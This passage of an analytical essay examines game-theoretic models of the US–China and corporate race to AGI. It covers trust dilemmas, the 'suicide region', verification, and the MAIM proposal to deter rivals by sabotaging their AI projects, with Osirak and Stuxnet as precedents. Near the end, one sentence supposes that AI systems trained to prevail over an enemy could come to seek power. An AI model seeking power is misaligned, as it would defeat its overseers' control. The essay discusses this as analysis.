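| 30 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 30 | 80% |
| 240 | 60 | −156 | −204 | −180 | 10% |

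One can read *c* as the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose accelerating brings a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. A government with a *c* of 10 then considers the catastrophe as bad as coming first is good. For a government with a *c* of 30 it is three times as bad, and for one with a *c* of 240 it is 24 times as bad. Three governments could therefore agree on the probability and still need very different amounts of trust.

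If careful development reduced a country's chance of winning by less, so that *x* was 0.4, the gain from racing would fall from 24 to 8. With a shared loss of 30, the required trust would fall from 80 to about 27 per cent. Safety methods that slow developers down less would therefore make restraint easier, even if they left the danger of racing unchanged.

A positive *B* is hard to reconcile with the fear that drives the race, because a state that expects the winner to dominate it would put *B* well below zero. If *B* is −100 and the other numbers stay the same, *g* rises to 60. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma even when the shared cost is 30, and at a shared cost of 240, the trust required rises from 10 to 25 per cent.

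People have long disagreed about whether defeat is worse than risking catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who thought the same way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it. Katzke and Futerman quote the opposite view from the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere and ending humanity.

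Abraham and colleagues also treat the shared cost as the same whether one country accelerates or both do, an assumption they suggest future work could change. This may make restraint look worse than it is, because in their model a country gains no safety by holding back while its rival races. If the cost is instead 30 when one country accelerates and 45 when both do, required trust falls from 80 to 60 per cent. If the second country's acceleration adds more than 24 to the cost, each country does better to hold back even when the other races.

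### How likely a catastrophe would have to be

Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argues that the nuclear comparison does not support an agreement. A state can build nuclear weapons and keep them to deter attack without using them. With AGI, Ash writes, building and firing are the same act, so a state that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival's system works. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

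*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies with a model in which both states can refrain from building ASI. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If only one builds it, that state is sure to succeed but may lose control of the ASI. If both try, each has an even chance of building it first, with the same risk of losing control. The winner gains as much as the loser loses, and a loss of control is a catastrophe for both.

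Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma then depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent, and the threshold reaches 50 per cent only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The post therefore rejects Ash's figure and concludes that, in game-theoretic terms, an agreement is feasible at levels of risk that several heads of AI companies already accept.

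This is a good reply to the claim that states must race whatever they believe about each other. But even in a trust dilemma, a state needs enough trust in its rival to hold back. The reasoning that gave *g*/*c* for the RAND model also gives the required trust here. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the required trust is 100 per cent when the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent, 44 per cent when it is 20 per cent, and 11 per cent when it is 50 per cent. A government that puts the risk only slightly above the 10 per cent threshold would therefore need to be almost certain that its rival would hold back too.

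The post also correctly finds that the threshold does not depend on how bad losing is, but the required trust does. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a government that sees a 20 per cent risk needs 62 per cent trust instead of 44 per cent. Ash is therefore right that the fear of losing is an obstacle to an agreement, though it doesn't make one impossible.

### Why a one-time prize weakens punishment

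Governments decide repeatedly whether to race. In many repeated games, players who would cheat in a single round cooperate because they expect cheating to be punished in later rounds. This works only if they care enough about the future and do not know which round will be the last. If they do know, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

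AGI would change this because a country that developed it could end the game. In each round of Abraham and colleagues' repeated version, the countries choose their pace and AGI has some chance of arriving. Under the "grim trigger" strategy they examine, both countries are careful until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. The country that accelerated first suffers this punishment only if AGI has not yet arrived.

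In the earlier case with a shared cost of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if they play only once. If we ignore any income from AI before AGI arrives, a country that stays careful can expect 60. If it cheats, it can expect 74 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it does not, because both countries then race. A country therefore gains by cheating only if the chance that AGI arrives in that round is above 10/24, or about 42 per cent. Below that, the threat of punishment can keep both countries careful, even though each would have raced in a single round.

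A round in this game is roughly the time a state can cheat before its rival notices and responds. When AGI is decades away, the chance that it arrives within a few months is tiny, so the threat of punishment is strong. During an intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough to finish the race. The threat would then be weak, and each state would have more reason to suspect the other of cheating.

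Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is unlikely to come soon, restraint is stable if careful development earns more in the meantime than racing does. It may earn more if racing leads to accidents or wastes resources. But it may earn less if faster progress brings better products and more customers, and a long wait for AGI would then make restraint harder to maintain.

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Root then repeats the game, adds "wonder weapons" that result from AGI breakthroughs and allows pre-emptive strikes, and each change makes the rivalry less stable. Root finds room for cooperation only after adding risks that accumulate and threaten both countries.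 The two RAND papers differ on whether repetition helps, but in both the size of the shared risk is central.

### Equal players and shared beliefs

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same chances, payoffs and beliefs. Rough equality is a reasonable starting point for their AI models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. But the United States is far ahead in chips, and an unequal race gives the leader and the follower different reasons to hold back.

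Two countries with equal capabilities can still have different payoffs. Suppose the United States puts the shared cost at 240 and China puts it at 30, with the other numbers as before. The United States then needs 10 per cent trust and China needs 80 per cent. An agreement would depend mostly on whether China believed American promises, however much the United States feared a catastrophe.

Each government also has to guess what the other believes. Suppose two governments both put the shared harm at 30, and each would hold back only if it were at least 80 per cent sure that the other would too. Each thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the other puts the harm at only 10 and will race regardless. Neither can then be more than 75 per cent sure that the other will hold back, so both race, even though both would have kept an agreement. If they put the shared harm at 240, they would hold back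 despite the same doubt. Distrust therefore does the most damage when governments consider the risk serious but not overwhelming.

There is little public evidence of what leaders believe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". It also cites a recent speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but says that outsiders can't easily tell what to make of this. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its developers intend. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) stresses that perceptions of the risk drive these choices, whatever the real risk is.

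*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) summarises economists' work on how such doubts spread. In a model by Baliga and Sjöström, a few states would arm whatever their rivals did. If such states are very rare, even statements that require no sacrifice can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that distrust can sustain itself when some players really are hostile and others misread past events. Talk is thus most useful when each side already thinks the other is probably willing to hold back. Katzke and Futerman do not expect promises alone to be enough when a state's survival is at stake, so they look to verification, which can raise trust without changing the payoffs.

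Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms, each of which suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. At intermediate levels, they may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A modest increase in trust might therefore change nothing or make restraint possible, depending on how much trust there was to begin with.

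### States that do not act as one

Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments decide how fast their companies develop AGI. At present, the companies largely decide this themselves, and some of their leaders describe their position as a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because a chief executive risks little by supporting a pause that nobody is offering.

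Restraint is harder when many developers must take part. Rendall and colleagues warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines what happens to everyone. Suppose a country has five leading laboratories and its rival is 95 per cent sure that each one will hold back. If the laboratories decide independently, the rival can be only about 77 per cent sure that all five will, which is too little if it needs to be 80 per cent sure. A government can improve these odds by regulating its own companies, but its rival then has to trust both its intentions and its ability to enforce the rules.

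A state's leaders may also want different things than its citizens do. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power as a danger of racing, but a leader who expected to hold that power might see it as a benefit of winning. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested a more personal motive, which is that building ASI quickly could determine whether a decision-maker dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. In the RAND model, both motives would raise the value of coming first, and a leader with these motives would need more trust before agreeing to hold back.

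## Why a race under way is harder to stop

In the two basic games, a race is a single choice that two equal states make simultaneously. In a real race, one state is usually ahead, each has some idea of the other's progress, and either can change course later. Models that include these features give different results on whether a worse catastrophe would make states more cautious.

### Hostility, numbers and knowledge

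*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later authors still use as a starting point. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of skill, between zero and some maximum, and then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its caution, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a caution of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance that its AI causes a disaster.

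A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. What it gets when a rival succeeds depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at half enmity it is worth 0.5. If the maximum skill is 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any team's skill, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
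|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, half enmity** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, full enmity** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, full enmity** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility and extra teams both make disaster more likely in these cases. But extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

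Surprisingly, the risk of disaster tends to be higher when every team knows everyone's skill. The leader is then only as careful as its lead allows. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a caution of 0.3 and so runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut so many corners. But knowing rivals' skill sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams, half enmity and a maximum skill of 1, the risk is 42 per cent if the teams know each other's skill and 56 per cent if each knows only its own.

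*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous on average only under an extreme assumption, that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. If such knowledge usually increased the danger, it would be a serious objection to inspections. In the paper's model, a lead only improves a team's chances. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut more corners, and the first effect is usually larger unless small leads decide the race. The model also lets the loser's AI cause a disaster. This raises the risk, partly because losers tend to be the weaker teams that cut the most corners, and partly because each team relies on the other's precautions.

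Their assumption is more realistic for most AI development, since a laboratory can lose a small lead by choosing the wrong line of research. But an intelligence explosion could make small leads decisive, in which case Armstrong and colleagues' warning would apply. Neither model allows for agreements in which teams hold back on condition that they can check each other, although such agreements are the main reason states want inspections. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

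### The case for going faster

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could be safer because it would shorten the riskiest period, the time before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, what they intend and what would provoke them. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrives, she suggests, it might help leaders avoid war by simulating, for example, how a rival would respond to a blockade.

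Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of uncertainty that going faster could shorten. If the forecasts of late 2026 are roughly right, that period may last only a few years anyway, and going faster would mostly take time away from safety research and diplomacy. She also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, computing use and similar signs. But she admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and a race makes hiding more attractive.

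Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argues in the same collection that speed is itself a danger. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies once held some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. This behaviour matches the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model and is a good reason to doubt that a faster race would be calmer. Most of the benefit that Kreps describes would come from transparency, which governments could seek whatever the speed of the race.

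### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race to ASI or pause. Their choices depend on four quantities:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning safely, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI is how bad losing control would be, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely.
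- Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether and how anyone can build ASI. In the formulas it determines how often the weaker state wins, so it works much like the role of chance in Emery and colleagues' model.

A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its ASI, while a state that pauses has no such risk. Roussel and colleagues based the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, but it is best read as a reasonable guess because survey results vary. The median estimate for human extinction is often about 5 per cent, while between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of similarly extreme outcomes.

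There are four possible outcomes: both states race, both pause, they face a trust dilemma, or the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call the last outcome "Subversion".

Suppose the loser gets nothing and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 in their formulas). If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If only one of them pauses, the other's chance rises to 82 per cent. Now suppose instead that one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. If it pauses alone, the laggard's chance rises from 12 to 38 per cent. The formulas give these outcomes for different costs of uncontrolled ASI:

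| Outcome | Two equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | Cost below 1.6 | Cost below 1.4 |
| **Trust dilemma** | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| **Leader pauses, laggard races** | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Both pause** | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A large lead thus makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win without taking risks. But the laggard expects to lose if it is careful, so it has more reason to gamble. Aschenbrenner hoped that a two-year American lead would leave time for a pause to improve safety, but in this model such a pause could be China's best opportunity to catch up. However, if both governments in the model consider a loss of control more than 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, both pause without needing to trust each other.

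Greater technological uncertainty makes restraint easier here too, because speed is less likely to decide the winner and a state therefore has less reason to take risks for it. If uncertainty doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, two equal states both pause once the cost is above 2.2, instead of 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on ASI could be in each state's own interest. Their model supports a weaker claim. When both states "pause" in the model, one of them still wins the race, and does so safely, which is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. They also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which makes a moratorium more plausible. Much of their evidence is open letters, opinion polls and government actions from 2023 and 2024, which reveal little about the Trump administration.

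Their model also allows each state only one decision, so a leader that pauses cannot speed up again if it sees the laggard racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The leader may then stop until either safety research or its rival catches up. The rival can safely race in the meantime, because only the most advanced system creates danger. Once the firms are level, both can hold back, since each knows that racing would lead the other to race too.

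When the risk of disaster is low, this restraint fails and both firms race. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, and when the risk is high, only restraint is stable. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But a firm that lets a rival catch up loses some profit, while a state that expects the winner to dominate the world would give up its protection by doing the same. The comparison is therefore more convincing for governments that doubt a small lead would be decisive.

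### The suicide region

A worse catastrophe makes restraint easier in both of those models. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this may not hold once a race is under way. Tan considers two states close to deploying AGI, each of which compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first.

Suppose the first state to deploy gets a prize worth 10 if its AGI is safe, and the other gets nothing. Deployment carries a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −100 to each state. Leaving aside development costs, the first state expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. The second faces the same risk with no chance of the prize, so it expects −20. If neither deploys, both get 0.

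Each state does better by going first than by going second, although both would be better off if neither deployed. A worse catastrophe doesn't change the advantage of going first. If the catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the first state's expected payoff is −192 and the second's is −200. The difference is still 8, because the catastrophe lowers both payoffs by the same amount. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

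The "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a state deploys to avoid coming second, even though it expects deployment to leave it worse off than if nobody had deployed. In the first example, deployment breaks even at a prize of 25, so any smaller prize falls in the region. If the loss from catastrophe is 1,000, the break-even prize rises to 250, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

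Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, under which a state that does not attack can expect to survive. The destruction a nuclear war would cause is therefore a reason to wait rather than attack, and the greater it is, the less attractive an attack becomes. A state that waits while its rival deploys AGI cannot count on surviving.

Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a government puts the risk from its own AGI at 20 per cent and the risk from its rival's at 30 per cent. It then expects −30 from coming second, and the advantage of going first rises from 8 to 18. If the catastrophe is scored at −1,000 instead of −100, the advantage is 108. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and sees it in the way some heads of AI companies justify their own haste. A government would prefer to wait if it put the risk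 from its rival's AGI at only 10 per cent, because it would expect −10 from coming second and −12 from coming first. But governments that distrust each other are unlikely to rate each other's precautions so highly.

### Whether the rival will deploy anyway

The catastrophe cancels out only because somebody deploys in both outcomes Tan compares. Tan says the model covers a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default", while the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues covers the choice before a race begins. If the rival will deploy whatever a state does, the state cannot prevent the catastrophe by holding back. But if both states can credibly halt, each compares −12 with 0, and the catastrophe counts in full.

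Holding back can be a state's better choice even if it is not certain that its rival will halt. Suppose the rival halts with probability *t*, and a state that decides to deploy is sure to go first. Deploying is then worth −12 and holding back is worth −20 × (1 − *t*), so holding back is better once *t* is above 40 per cent. If the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, *t* only has to be above 4 per cent. A worse catastrophe therefore lowers the trust a state needs in its rival, as it did in the RAND model.

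This assumption accounts for most of the disagreement between Tan and the more hopeful models. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of Tan's argument for policymakers, concludes that trust cannot stop the race. That is correct if there is no chance that the rival will hold back, but it assumes what an agreement would try to change. Tan also expects that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself, because the fear of coming second would remain. But if there is some chance that the rival will halt, a disaster that made both governments more afraid could also make it easier to agree on a halt.

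The effect of restraint also matters in Root's sequence of games, where cooperation becomes possible only once dangers such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to other actors build up over time. This is plausibly because a state can still reduce a danger that builds up gradually by stopping partway, whereas in Tan's model the danger comes from a single deployment that the rival will make anyway.

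Whether a halt is credible depends partly on how soon a rival would see it. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can each stop permanently. If each sees at once when the other stops, then past a certain level of risk a firm can stop and be sure its rival will follow, so neither races forever. If the news arrives late, the firm that stopped falls behind while its rival's work continues to endanger both. With a long enough delay, both may race until disaster. But each firm would prefer to stop second, and with faster news it loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore make an early stop harder, although a larger improvement makes it easier again.

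If one AI company slows down alone, its rivals may slow down only part of the way, and the risk of catastrophe then falls much less than if all of them had slowed down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches this result by modelling three companies in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both numbers are assumptions taken from an AI Futures Project scenario. In the model, a common limit on the share of computing power that companies use for research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent.

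Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. In Gan's model, the risk would remain at about 54 per cent even if every company had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, though the numbers depend heavily on the scenario. The reasoning also applies to states, since an agreement that improves safety without limiting speed leaves each side just as afraid of coming second.

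Tan proposes reducing the loss from coming second. If the two states in the earlier example agreed to split the prize equally, each would expect −16 whoever deployed, and neither would gain by going first. But a winner strong enough to dominate its rival could refuse to share. Tan also suggests that anyone who deploys an uncertified AGI should forfeit a large deposit. To remove the suicide region, the deposit would have to equal twice one player's loss from a global catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay. A smaller deposit might restrain companies, but no authority could collect one from the United States or China.

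Tan expects verification to help while both states are far from deployment. A state that can see that its rival is years away has time to make its own system safe. But if inspectors find that the rival is about to deploy, the state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system before it loses for good. Governments therefore have a strong reason to agree on a halt before either side is close to deployment.

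## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that cannot get its rival to agree to a halt might try to force one with threats. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, states would deter each other from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. If the threats worked, governments could hold back without relying on each other's promises, and no state would have to carry out an attack.

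### The proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and would put everyone in danger if it loses control. Either outcome threatens the government's survival, so the government will try to disable the project before the rival finishes. They expect every capable state to reason like this, which would make an open bid for dominance self-defeating.

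A state could escalate gradually, first spying on its rival's AI projects, then covertly degrading training runs, then attacking data centres with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, striking them physically. The later steps are harder to hide and more likely to start a war, so a state can show growing alarm while leaving its rival time to stop.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists measures that could keep escalation under control. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance and keep discussing which kinds of AI development they would not tolerate. They would avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that a rival saw it as a drastic escalation. Later, they would let each other verify what the data centres were doing. The original paper also recommended building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill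 fewer people.

The three wrote that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Their Time article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, makes the weaker claim that states "may soon enter" such a relationship, which fits the evidence better. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that intelligence services already watch foreign AI laboratories and that cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. But a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees no sign that either Washington or Beijing yet thinks in these terms. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends rehearsing when and how the US government could step in to keep China from reaching AGI, which suggests that American policy on the question is far from settled.

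IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes predicting that states will sabotage each other's projects from recommending that they do so. Its author is about 70 per cent confident that China would come to expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. China would still have to decide that sabotage was the best response.

### Why a promise would not be enough

The leading state could try to prevent sabotage by promising never to use its superintelligence against anyone. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article on why states fight even though war is costly, explains why such promises fail. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use power it does not yet have, because nobody can make it keep the promise once it has the power. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. A rival may therefore launch a preventive attack to stop the rising state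 from becoming stronger.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 now and 1,000 over the years to come. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything, and each loses 50 from the fighting whether or not it wins. Each therefore expects 500 from war (0.5 × 1,100 − 50). An equal split would give each 550, so both would prefer a deal.

Now suppose one of them is about to build superintelligence, after which the other would have only a 10 per cent chance of winning a war. The declining state would then expect 50 from fighting (0.1 × 1,000 − 50), and the rising state would have no reason to offer it more. Even if the declining state received the whole 100 now, it could count on only 150 by keeping the peace, so it does better to attack immediately. The rising state would be willing to promise it half of the future to prevent the attack, but would have no reason to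 keep that promise once it had superintelligence.

With these numbers, peace is possible as long as the declining state's chance of winning a later war stays above 45 per cent. Preventive attack therefore becomes more tempting when a state expects a large and sudden shift in power, which many people expect from an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American assurances would comfort Russia, for example. The state leading the race might also attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

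Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives reasons why China might not attack even if it was behind. It could let American companies do the difficult research, steal the results and try to use them more effectively. An attack would then destroy research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. Waiting to copy American research makes sense if China expects to have time to catch up, but not if it believes that the first superintelligence would be decisive.

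MAIM is meant to avoid the commitment problem. If each state can stop the other's project before it produces a decisive advantage, neither has to trust the other's promises about how it would use that advantage.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first attack. The two threats work differently:

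| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What the threatened attack would destroy** | Cities and much of the population | An AI project |
| **When a state would carry it out** | After a nuclear attack | Before its rival finishes the project |
| **What would trigger it** | Nuclear explosions | A judgement that the project is too dangerous |
| **What the state would gain** | Mostly revenge | Protection against domination |
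| **Whether the threat survives a first blow** | Yes, if enough weapons survive | Perhaps not, if the rival gets ASI first |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM could work as MAD has, partly because they think retaliation would be less reliable and a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. They argue that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody identifies the saboteur, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a state.

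A threat of sabotage is in one respect easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because a government that stops a rival's bid for dominance gets something it badly wants. A president whose cities are already in ruins gains little by destroying the enemy's, and Cold War strategists worried about whether anyone would retaliate.

The last row of the table shows MAIM's main weakness. Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. During the Cold War, neither superpower could gain by striking first, so neither had to act quickly in a crisis. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its chance to attack, because a rival with superintelligence might be able to block any attempt. Each side would therefore want to act early, when it knew least about what the other was doing.

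The Cold War balance also depended on each side protecting its weapons while leaving its cities exposed. An AI project is both the target a rival threatens and the source of future weapons, so a government can't protect the source while leaving the target exposed.

### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected in a 2025 RAND commentary that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter rivals. A state would lose about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue.

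The less a state would lose if its project were sabotaged, the more likely sabotage must be to deter it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state that gets it, holding back is worth 0, and trying but being stopped by sabotage means a loss of *L*. The state is deterred only if the chance of being stopped is above 100/(100 + *L*). If the loss is mostly wasted investment and *L* is only 10, that chance has to be above 91 per cent. If sabotage also brings a serious conflict and *L* is 100, a chance above 50 per cent is enough. For a threat of nuclear war, with a loss of 10,000, a chance of about 1 per cent would be enough. Nuclear deterrence can therefore work even when there is a good deal of doubt about whether a government would carry out its threat, but a threat to an AI project alone deters only if the state thinks it will very likely be stopped.

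Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated AI research, would give the state a reason to choose safer ones. The state would also have to divert money from research to protection, and if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will delay destabilising development for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. This is a sensible defence, but the benefits it describes are much weaker than the "assured" malfunction in MAIM's name.

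Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect sabotage to achieve no more than a delay. It can stop a large data centre, but researchers elsewhere can still find better algorithms or design better chips, which may eventually make large data centres unnecessary. A delay could still give people time to work on safety. But governments in a long standoff might train their AI systems to prevail over an enemy, which could encourage the systems to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say which effect would be larger.

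### Osirak and Stuxnet

Two attacks on nuclear programmes give some idea of how long sabotage can delay a project. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. They wrecked it within about two minutes, and Israel lost no aircraft. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

The raid destroyed its target but did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The new programme relied on enriching uranium, which was harder and slower than using a reactor, but ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and the investment from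 $400 million to $10 billion. Other experts came to regard Hamza as unreliable, so these figures may be much too high, but they are consistent with Braut-Hegghammer's account.

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have disabled about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials thought the sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics inside and outside the government noted that Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered.

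Secret sabotage can slow a rival without deterring it. Stuxnet did its damage while Iranian engineers could still blame faulty equipment. A government that does not know it is under attack has no reason to change its plans, and one that finds out can repair the damage and improve its defences. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence does not require the victim to know who attacked it, but the victim must at least know that someone might sabotage its project.

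A delay of a year or two could matter more in AI than it did in Iran, because the leading state may be ahead by only a few months. If the trailing state delayed the leader by a year, it would probably take the lead and become the next target. A state that lost an AI project to an attack might also respond as Iraq did, by starting again in secret with more money, and it might have less patience for safety.

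Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The closest American precedent for attacking a much larger country's programme came before China's first nuclear test in October 1964, when American officials considered attacking its nuclear facilities. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China could not retaliate with nuclear weapons at the time, but it now has several hundred warheads.

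### Hardened and dispersed projects

Hendrycks and Khoja think that states could disrupt frontier AI development fairly easily, at least for now. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

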